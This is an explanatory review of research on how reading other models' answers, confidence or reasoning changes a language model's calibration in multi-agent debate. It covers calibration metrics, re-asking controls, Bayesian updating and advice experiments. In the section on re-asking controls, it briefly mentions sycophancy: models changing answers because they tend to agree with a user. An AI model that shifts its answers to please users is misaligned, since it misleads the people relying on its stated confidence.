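# How seeing other models' confidence or reasoning affects a language model's calibration

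## The two-round test and how calibration is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If the prompt asks for it, the model will state a confidence in its answer, such as "80%". Calibration is how closely these confidences match the share of answers that are right. If a model is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Engineers now often run several models together, so that each reads the others' responses before it gives a final answer. The user may have only the stated confidence to judge that answer by, so it matters whether reading the other responses makes a model's calibration better or worse. Experimenters can test this by asking the model the same question twice, before and after it reads them.

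The two-round design is older than language models. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described a procedure from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the panel's answers, and answer again. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that opinions usually converged over the rounds. A panel can converge on a wrong figure, however, and Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Psychologists later had people share their confidence as well as their answers. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that pairs who looked for a faint visual signal and discussed their disagreements did better than the better partner alone.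 *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews Koriat's finding that partners rely on each other's confidence even when it is misleading, and that pairs then do worse than individuals. The human study closest to the present test is Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, in which 59 people answered factual questions, rated their confidence, saw another participant's answer and rating, and revised both. After the revision, high confidence was a less reliable sign of accuracy. In 2023 Du and colleagues applied the idea to language models as "multi-agent debate", in which several copies of a model read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*,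 then claimed that such deliberation improves calibration.

### One question, asked twice

In the first round of the test, the model answers a question alone and states its confidence. Asked "Which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Saturn?", it might correctly choose (C) with 70% confidence. The experimenter then adds the peers' output to the conversation, perhaps six lines in which six named peers all choose (D), and asks for a final answer and a new confidence. The model may keep (C) but drop to 55%, or switch to (D) at 85%. After some hundreds of questions, the experimenter can compare the model's calibration in the two rounds.

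Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, ran a test of this kind on four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 2,500 multiple-choice questions. They scripted the peers, drawing names from a list and lines from templates such as "I am leaning toward (D)". This let them choose how many peers were right and show six wrong votes to a model whose first answer was correct. Experimenters don't have that control in a live debate. In the standard form, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out formally in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, every model reads all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and revises its answer. After the last round, a majority vote decides the group's answer. What the peers write depends on their own answers, so an experimenter who wants to see the effect of a unanimous wrong panel has to wait for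 one to occur.

A display of peer output can contain votes, confidence or reasoning. A vote is the bare answer, "(D)". With confidence it becomes "(D), 90%", which is worth something only so far as the peer's own confidence tracks its accuracy. A peer that gives its reasoning might write "(D), because Saturn is the least dense planet and so spins fastest", and here the model has a claim that it could examine and reject. (Density does not set the speed at which a planet spins.)

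Many experiments show a model several kinds of information about its peers at once. Zhu and colleagues pass on each answer with a confidence from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues give each model one argument for its own side and one against it, both with ratings and written feedback from the group. If calibration changes after a display like that, we can't tell which part of it was responsible. Even a display of votes can convey some confidence through its wording. In one condition of *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), a peer called Alice is "fairly sure" of her answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tests the effect of wording alone by keeping the peer's estimate the same and changing only the phrases around it from certain to doubtful. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of reasoning from that of votes. Each model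 goes through separate second rounds from the same first answer, one with the peers' votes and one with votes and reasoning.

### Calibration, discrimination and the scores

A set of answers is calibrated if, among those with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers. The 70% on Jupiter is therefore neither calibrated nor miscalibrated by itself. The usual measures all need a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer.

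Suppose a model answers twenty questions in the first round. It gives ten answers at 80% confidence, of which eight are right, and ten at 60%, of which four are right. Its accuracy is 60% and its mean confidence is 70%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these distances with the number of answers in each bin as the weight:

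$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here the ten answers given at 80% confidence have no calibration error, and the ten at 60% are off by 20 percentage points, so the ECE is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.10.

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

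$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 80% confidence has a squared error of 0.04, and a wrong one has 0.64. At 60%, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the twenty answers is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.36 = 4.40, so the mean is 0.22.

Log loss replaces the square with a logarithm:

$$\mathrm{LL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

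It comes to 0.63 for the twenty answers. The two penalties differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a Brier penalty of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, and a log loss of 4.6. At 100% confidence, the log loss for a wrong answer is infinite.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with each tie counted as half a win. The example has 12 right and 8 wrong answers, which make 96 pairs. Of these, 48 win, 40 tie and 8 lose, so AUROC is (48 + 20)/96, or 0.71. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

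In the second round, the model reads its peers' responses and answers the same twenty questions again. It gets thirteen right, one more than before, and states 90% confidence in every answer. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65% and mean confidence from 70% to 90%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 25. For comparison, the table also includes a model that gives the first-round answers but states 60% confidence, its average accuracy, in each one.

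| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 60% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| First-round answers, all at 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Second round, all at 90% | 65% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

An experiment that reports only accuracy would count the second round as a gain. All four scores have in fact become worse.

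The middle row is calibrated, but its constant confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) points out that a model which always outputs the average is calibrated by definition. The same could happen in a two-round test. If reading the peers moved every confidence to the model's average accuracy, ECE would fall, but the confidences would no longer separate stronger answers from weaker ones. The Brier score reflects this loss because it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the first two rows. The original first round adds 0.02 for calibration error and subtracts 0.04 for resolution, which measures how well the confidences separate stronger answers from weaker ones. Its total is 0.22. The constant 60% has no resolution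 to subtract, so it scores 0.24, which is worse despite its perfect ECE.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. It has no sign, so a value of 0.10 may come from overconfidence or underconfidence. It is best read alongside mean confidence and accuracy.

If the model switches from (C) to (D) in the second round, its two confidences are about different answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) therefore tracks confidence in the option the model chose first, whether or not the model kept it, and records the change in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where a move from 75% to 98% counts as +2.8. This is a good way to study how strongly advice moves a model, but measuring calibration in the second round requires the model's confidence in its final answer.

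### Stated confidence and output probability

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. The reply may be a percentage, a mark out of ten or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. The other way is to read the probability that the model's output layer assigns to the answer. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Hu and Qu take the probabilities of the option letters where the answer should appear and rescale them to add up to one. If (C) has 0.42, (D) has 0.14 and the other two letters have 0.02 each, the confidence in (C) is 0.42/0.60, or 70%.

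These readings can disagree because they measure different things. A stated confidence is text the model generates about its answer, and training can change how a model writes about certainty without changing how often it is right. An output probability applies to a particular wording after a particular prompt, so a correct answer phrased unusually can have a low probability. In the models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audits, stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 points above output probability for the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, was right on 16% of the questions, with an ECE of 0.50 by output probability and 0.78 by stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal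 prompt. This limits a two-round test, because a model that starts at 95% on nearly everything has little room to become more confident. If its stated confidence stays flat after it has read its peers' responses, that is weak evidence that the responses had no effect.

Output probability has a different drawback, which is that it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only that text. The mean probability of the same answers was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and its probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of context reversed which reading had the lower ECE. They did not test peer messages, but these also add text before the answer, so some of the change in a second-round probability may come from the altered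 prompt alone.

A calibration result therefore applies only to the confidence measure that produced it. Some experiments collect confidence ratings that cannot be used to measure calibration. Qu and colleagues, for example, treat their 1–10 rating as a self-report, not a probability, so it can show whether confidence rose or fell but not whether it matched accuracy.

### Why the test needs a re-asking control

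Models change some answers when asked a second time, even if they see no peer output. Sampling varies between calls, and a prompt to reconsider may suggest that the first answer was wrong, which might sway a model that tends to agree with its user (sycophancy). Comparing the two rounds therefore attributes to peers some changes that would have happened without them. A re-asking control corrects for this by asking the model the same question again without showing it peer output.

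Hao and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how much of the change between rounds comes from re-asking alone. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, on which five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had disagreed. When the copies reconsidered alone, 37% of the answers changed. When they saw their peers' votes, 47% changed, and when they saw both votes and reasoning, 51% changed. Accuracy on these questions rose from 36.9% in the first round to 42.2% after re-asking alone, and to 45.9% after the copies saw votes and reasoning. Re-asking alone therefore accounts for 5.3 of the 9.0 points that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the peers.

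No standard correction can replace the control, because the effect of re-asking varies too much. On the same benchmark, re-asking changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's. The effect also depends on wording. On another set of questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of GPT-4o's answers, while an explicit instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%. Hu and Qu found that a plain request to double-check turned 10.3% of right answers into wrong ones, and that six lines of neutral reminders, which asserted no answer, raised this to 19.7%. The control should also keep the model's first answer in the same place in the conversation, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

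These figures concern answers and accuracy. To isolate the effect on calibration, the experimenter must also record confidence in the control and subtract the control's change in the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the twenty-question example, that gap grew by 15 points, from 10 to 25. Suppose that re-asking without peers had left accuracy at 60% and raised mean confidence to 80%. The gap would then have grown by 10 points without peers, so the peers would account for only 5 of the 15.

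## What an ideal reasoner would do with a peer's confidence

The re-asking control isolates the change in confidence that the peers cause, but it doesn't show whether that change was the right size. We can judge the size using Bayes' rule, which gives the confidence a reasoner should hold after seeing new evidence if it knows how reliable the evidence is.

### The odds calculation

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 0.80 is 4 to 1, or just 4. Take a question with two possible answers and an even prior, meaning that neither answer is more likely before anyone looks at the evidence. If the model and its peer are both calibrated, and each errs independently of the other, an ideal reasoner multiplies their odds:

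$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\times\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Suppose the model is 70% sure of an answer and the peer gives the same answer at 80%. These confidences correspond to odds of 2.33 and 4. Multiplying the odds gives 9.33, so the combined confidence is 9.33/10.33, or 0.90.

A count of cases shows why the combined confidence can be higher than both original figures. Suppose there are 100 questions on which the model is always 70% sure of its answer and the peer is always 80% sure of its own. Both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6, so they agree on 62 questions and are right on 90% of those. They disagree on the other 38, and the peer is right on 24 of those, so the model should switch to the peer's answer and state 63%. This gets 80 questions right, the same as copying the peer every time, but it improves discrimination. Copied answers would all carry 80% confidence, whereas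 the combined figures separate answers that are right 90% of the time from answers that are right 63% of the time, and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.14.

With more than two options, the prior matters. On a four-option question, each option starts at 25%, or odds of 1/3, and both confidences already include that prior. The reasoner must count it only once, so it divides the product of the two odds by 1/3 and gets odds of 28, or a probability of 0.97. This assumes that each confidence leaves the remaining probability spread evenly over the other three options. The examples below use questions with two answers.

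Now suppose the peer's stated confidence is 98%, which corresponds to odds of 49. A model that accepts this figure multiplies it by its own odds of 7/3 and ends at a probability of 0.99. But if the peer is right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 98%, the model should multiply by odds of 1.5 instead. The product is then 3.5, or a probability of 0.78, so the model that accepted the 98% would be overconfident by 21 points on every such question.

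To use a peer's confidence, a model needs to know how often the peer is right when it states that confidence. If a small model states near-maximum confidence on almost every question, its confidence adds little information to its answer. The model also needs to adjust its own 70% for how often it is right at that level, and if it cannot tell when its own answers are right, it cannot tell good revisions from bad ones. Researchers have measured how far models depart from the Bayesian update when they hear from a single adviser, but even a model that updated perfectly on one adviser would still have to account for several advisers making the same mistakes.

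### Six peers are seldom six witnesses

Multiplying odds treats every peer as a separate witness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how badly that assumption fails for language models. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. Kohli then computed the correlation between the errors of each pair of models, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The mean was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of independent votes among *k* voters:

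$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\times 0.391}$$

For the nine models it comes to 2.18. However many more such models join the panel, it cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Mixing developers did not help much, since the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the "errors" are on sentences that people also dispute, but the effective number of independent voters was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

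The planet question shows how this affects confidence. The model chose (C) at 70%, and six peers chose (D). If these are the only two possible answers and each peer is right 60% of the time, each independent vote multiplies the odds of (D) by 1.5. Six independent votes multiply them by 1.5⁶, or 11.4. The model's initial odds for (C) are 2.33 to 1, so it should switch to (D) with 83% confidence. But with Kohli's correlation, the six peers amount to 2.03 effective votes, which multiply the odds of (D) by 1.5 to the power 2.03, or 2.28. The model should then stay with (C) at 51%. If it treats the six votes as independent, it will be more than 30 points too confident in (D).

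This discount is only a rough illustration. The effective number describes the variance of an average vote, and its derivation doesn't justify raising odds to that power. The discount also ignores the correlation between the model's own errors and those of its peers. It happens to do well on Kohli's unanimous items, where treating nine judges with an average accuracy of 68% on a three-way choice as 2.18 votes gives about a 92% chance that their shared answer is correct. But this is one check on one labelling task, and errors may be correlated quite differently on open-ended questions.

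Kohli's judges also voted without seeing each other's votes. In the later rounds of a debate, each model has read the others' answers, so its own answer may partly repeat theirs.

### Exchanging confidence and exchanging evidence

Suppose two peers both choose Jupiter at 80%. If both rely on the same textbook table, the second peer adds nothing and the confidence should stay at 80%. If they have separate evidence, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 and the confidence should be 94%. Both cases produce the same display, "(C), 80%" twice, so the model cannot infer from those numbers alone whether the peers' evidence is shared or separate.

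Peers' reasoning can show whether their answers rest on separate evidence. Two peers might both choose Jupiter, one because it recalls a table that gives the planet's day as just under ten hours, and the other because observers see the Great Red Spot come round again after about that long. It would take two separate mistakes for both observations to mislead. If six peers all choose Saturn because it is the least dense planet, they have given the model only one argument, which it can check. This works only if each explanation gives the evidence that the peer's answer actually rests on. Reasoning also doesn't make the peers themselves more independent. When Kohli had the nine judges reason step by step before they voted, the mean correlation of their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456.

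Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two Bayesian reasoners with the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge, which means that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, described how two such reasoners could reach agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn, without sharing the evidence behind them, and revising after each announcement. If each could have observed only finitely many things, they reach the same probability in finitely many steps.

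The probability that peers agree on may still differ from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, one peer sees the first coin, another sees the second, and the question is whether the coins match. Each peer's probability is 50% whatever it has seen. However many times they exchange this figure, they will stay at 50%, but if each had said "heads" or "tails", they would have known the answer. Their 50% is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish cases where the coins match from cases where they don't.

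An ideal reasoner infers the evidence behind each stated confidence and avoids counting its own evidence twice. Suppose a model at 70% and a peer at 80% have seen each other's confidence and both now state 90%. The peer's 90% already reflects the model's evidence, so an ideal reasoner stays at 90%. A model that treats the peer's 90% as an independent opinion multiplies the odds, 9.33 by 9.33, and arrives at 99%. If both do this once more, they reach 99.99% without any new evidence since the first exchange.

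Language models break several assumptions of these theorems. Models from different developers have no common prior. Copies of one model nearly do, but they also share most of their evidence, so they can learn little from each other. The theorems also assume that each reasoner announces its actual probability, but a model's stated confidence often differs from its output probability, and rounding to 80% or 90% hides differences in the underlying evidence. Beliefs must change only in response to evidence, but asking a model the same question again changes some of its answers. Each reasoner must also know that the other updates by Bayes' rule, which a model has no grounds to assume about its peers. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that models that converge have used their combined information well.

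### The martingale test

An ideal reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next update. If it expected to be more confident later, it would already have a reason to be more confident now. Its beliefs form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the present one.

The running example satisfies this. A model that is 70% sure of its answer expects the calibrated peer to agree with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Agreement would raise its confidence in that answer to 90%, and disagreement would lower it to 37%. The average is 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 = 0.70, which equals its starting confidence. The property applies only to belief in a fixed answer. Average confidence in the model's final answer can rise, in this example from 70% to 80%, because the model switches answers when the peer disagrees and has stronger evidence. The model's accuracy rises by the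 same amount.

This allows a test for drift that needs no answer key. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, take the belief *b* before a step of reasoning and the change Δ*b* after it, over many questions, and fit a straight line:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero, apart from sampling noise, if the beliefs form a martingale. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

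The slope is only indirectly related to calibration. Among the questions on which a model starts at 70%, the proposition is true 70% of the time if the first beliefs are calibrated. If the second beliefs are calibrated within that group, they must also average 70%. A non-zero slope therefore shows that at least one of the two sets of beliefs is miscalibrated, but not which. A model that starts too cautiously and then corrects itself also produces a positive slope, although its second beliefs are better. A zero slope does not rule out miscalibration either. If every belief rose by ten points, the drift would be entirely predictable, but it would appear in β₀, which the score leaves out.

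He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three system prompts. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned alone, step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. For forecasting it averaged 0.037 per step, so a belief that started 50 points higher moved up about 2 points more at each step. Forecasting setups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores, and at a slope of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. Slopes further from zero did not go with worse Brier scores for the conference papers.

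Debate, in which two copies of the same model argued opposite sides, removed the measurable drift in forecasting but apparently added to it for the conference papers. None of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were slightly negative. All 18 scores for the conference papers were positive, 11 of them significantly, and 13 were higher than when the same model reasoned alone under the same prompt.

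These scores also differ from the two-round test because GPT-4o, rather than the debaters, supplied the beliefs. Acting as a judge, it read the text and estimated how likely the proposition was after each step. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of other judges, including two people (correlations of 0.72 and 0.88), but they describe what an outside reader would conclude from the argument. If a model stated 95% but its text suggested 70%, its belief would be recorded as 70%.

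### Formal models of debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use a martingale to explain why debate often fails to improve accuracy. In their model, each agent's belief works like an urn of balls, with one colour for each answer. With 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, the agent gives the right answer with probability 0.7. In each round it sees every agent's latest answer, including its own, and adds one ball for each. If five identical agents debate, 3.5 of their answers are right on average, so the expected share of balls for the right answer becomes (7 + 3.5)/15, which is still 0.7. A group that happens to give five right answers rises to 0.8, and one that gives two falls to 0.6. Debate doesn't change the probability of a right answer on average, so any gain over a single agent comes from the vote.

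The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, including itself. Identical agents who all see each other meet this condition. Agents in a line or a ring may not, because after one round they have seen different answers. Agents of different ability may not meet it either.

The urn model and the ideal reasoner both have martingales, but of different quantities. An ideal reasoner's belief in a given answer stays constant on average when the average is taken without knowing whether that answer is right. Choi and colleagues track belief in the correct answer, which should rise on average for an ideal reasoner with an informative peer. In the running example, hearing the peer raises the model's average belief in the correct answer from 70% to 80% if its first answer was right, and from 30% to 52% if it was wrong. The constant average in the urn model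 therefore means that the agents pass on no new information about the truth, because every vote is a random draw from a belief they already share.

The urn model also affects calibration, which the theorem does not cover. The agents treat each other's draws as evidence, so their beliefs spread out over the rounds even though the average belief stays the same. On average, this raises the probability that an agent assigns to the answer it gives. With the ten balls above and five agents, that probability rises from 58% to 59% in the first round. Accuracy does not rise with it, so agents who were calibrated across many questions at the start would end up slightly overconfident. The effect is larger if the urn starts with fewer balls.

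Choi and colleagues tested the theorem only against accuracy, not against the confidence the models would have stated. For five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, average accuracy on medical questions stayed at 80% through five rounds, as predicted. But it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and from 77% to 73% on school mathematics, which does not look like the flat accuracy the theorem predicts. Voting on the first answers without debate gave 76.9% accuracy across the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for two rounds of debate followed by a vote.

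Other formal models describe how the probabilities themselves change. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology, in which each agent moves towards its neighbours' opinions but keeps giving some weight to its own initial opinion. Every final belief is then a weighted average of the initial ones, with weights that may vary from question to question. Because an average can't fall outside the range of the initial beliefs, agents at 70% and 80% would settle somewhere between. That is sensible if they hold the same evidence and differ only by noise, but too cautious if their evidence is independent and the right probability is 90%.

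In real debates, models' probabilities do leave that range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each copy gave probabilities for its top five diseases with a short explanation, then read one neighbour's output and revised, for five rounds. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B on a case of COVID, the probability of the right diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above the starting value of every copy. Over 30 runs per model, it rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of runs with Llama, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. The difference between the models depends on the 0.10 threshold, since with all three the probability rose more than 0.02 above the highest starting value in about 75% of runs.

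To account for the climb, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden anchor, a fixed belief *b* that pulls on the agent whatever its neighbour states. If the agent is at *x* and its neighbour at *y*, the next belief is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(y - x) + \beta\,(b - x)$$

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.34, an agent at 0.60 whose neighbour is at 0.65 and whose anchor is at 0.95 moves to 0.60 + 0.015 + 0.119, or about 0.73. This puts it above its neighbour, even though it received no argument from outside. If the anchor is the agent's initial opinion, the equation reduces to Friedkin–Johnsen-style averaging.

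An extra free parameter always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so Pokharel and Dantu also predicted the changes in runs they had left out. For Llama, the anchor explained 44% of the variance in these changes, against about 5% for the averaging models. For Qwen it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss it did far worse. The anchor is therefore well supported only for Llama, on ten diagnosis cases. Even there, it is inferred from the model's outputs, and nobody has located it inside the network.

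Bayesian updating could also explain the same climb. The copies exchanged explanations, and a copy that learned something new from its neighbour's explanation should sometimes end up more confident than any copy was at the start, just as 70% and 80% combine to 90%. Re-asking alone could account for part of the rise as well, since none of the experiments had a copy reconsider without a neighbour. Comparing the final confidence with the share of right answers would show whether the climbs were justified. Pokharel and Dantu did not make that comparison, but they do report accuracy. Llama, whose probabilities climbed furthest, ended with the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, and the other two models in 57%.

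## Experiments with one adviser whose estimate or reliability is stated

The odds calculation requires the model's own confidence and its peer's reliability. In a live debate nobody knows how reliable the peer is, so some researchers invent an adviser and state its accuracy or its estimate in the prompt. When they state the accuracy, they can compute the confidence an ideal reasoner would reach and compare it with the model's.

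### Advice about the latitude of a city

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models two-option questions such as "What is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak? a) 16.8 b) 25.3". After the model answered, a second prompt showed it the answer of another language model, which was described as trained on the same dataset and right on, for example, 70% of these questions. The first model could then change its answer.

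The experimenters invented the adviser and made it agree with the model's first answer, contradict it, or stay neutral, with "xx" in place of an answer. They set its stated accuracy at six levels from 50% (chance) to 100%. They either left the model's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". They tested each question with all 36 combinations of these conditions.

A model's only record of its first answer is the text of the conversation, so replacing that answer with "xx" hides it in a way that would be impossible with a human participant. The model then answers the question as if for the first time, while the experimenters still have its original confidence. The condition with a hidden answer and neutral advice therefore serves as a control for the effect of asking the question again.

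Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, which answered 2,000 questions per condition. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o answered 500 per condition, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 150. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the adviser, so the analysis excludes it. The wrong latitude was 50% away from the true one for the Gemma models and 6.25% away for the OpenAI models, because the original questions were too easy for them. These gaps kept first-round accuracy between 76% and 82%.

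Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in these experiments as output probability. They used temperature scaling, which divides the output layer's scores for the letters "a" and "b" by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. For Gemma 3 12B they chose a temperature of 3.3, which minimised ECE on 40,000 separate questions. With two options, it turns a raw 99% into 80%. After scaling, the model had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88 in the first round. They had no access to output-layer scores for o1-preview, so for that model they measured only changes of answer.

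When the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B changed 85.0% of its answers if its first answer was hidden from it and 39.2% if the answer was visible. Under neutral advice, it never changed a visible answer, and the reported averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones. Under opposing advice, o1-preview showed a similar drop, from 81.8% when the first answer was hidden to 36.2% when it was visible. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 87.9% to 83.8%.

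All four models changed their answers more often when the opposing adviser had a higher stated accuracy, as they should, but Gemma 3 12B switched far too easily. When two parties disagree on a two-option question, exactly one is right, so an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, even if the two tend to make the same mistakes. An adviser with 60% accuracy should therefore not overturn an answer held with 70% confidence. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, it switched more than half the time for such an adviser unless its first confidence was above 92%. This threshold was 96% for an adviser with 70% accuracy and 77% for one with 50% accuracy, whose answers contain no information.

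To measure the error, Kumaran and colleagues divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule would give. With the first answer hidden, the ratio for Gemma 3 12B averaged 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.10 for agreeing advice. The averages were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. With the first answer visible, Gemma 3 12B still overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0, after a correction for the effect of seeing its own answer.

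The average of 2.58 cannot apply to every question. An ideal reasoner who is 75% confident drops to 43% when an adviser with 80% accuracy disagrees, and a fall 2.58 times as large would end below zero. The ratio must therefore be highest for advisers with low stated accuracy, for whom the ideal change is small.

### Too confident and not confident enough

A second measure, which is easier to interpret, is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal confidence in that answer. A positive gap means overconfidence.

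| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hidden | 0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| Neutral | Visible | 21.0 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 5.1 | 2.7 | −1.5 |
| Agrees | Visible | 9.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 8.6 | 0.7 | −25.0 |

The same model can be both overconfident and underconfident because two parts of the prompt change its confidence in opposite directions. A visible first answer raises confidence in that answer, although it adds no evidence about the city. An opposing answer lowers confidence too much. When the prompt contains both, the errors partly cancel. The rows above suggest that Gemma 3 27B's gap of 0.7 points in the last row results from two large errors offsetting each other, rather than from nearly perfect updating. In GPT-4o, the opposing answer had a much stronger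 effect than the visible first answer.

In the neutral condition, with its answer hidden and no advice, GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer was already 15.4 points lower in the second round. If the effects add, re-asking and the changed prompt account for about half of the 31-point underconfidence in the GPT-4o column. Re-asking accounts for almost none of Gemma 3 12B's underconfidence.

A model that is underconfident in its first answer can be overconfident in its final one by the same amount. If it should be 67% sure of (a) but ends at 40%, it switches to (b) and is 60% sure of that, when it should be 33% sure. Gemma switched on 85% of questions when its first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, so a user who saw only the final answers would mostly have seen overconfidence relative to the ideal.

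Kumaran and colleagues found evidence against two explanations for why the model tends to keep an answer it can see. The first is that the model simply copies the answer. When they asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's visible answer with the wrong one, the model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, against 8.8% of its own visible answers, so it was still using the question. The second is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The effect persisted, however, when the prompt itself listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, including the ones in the questions.

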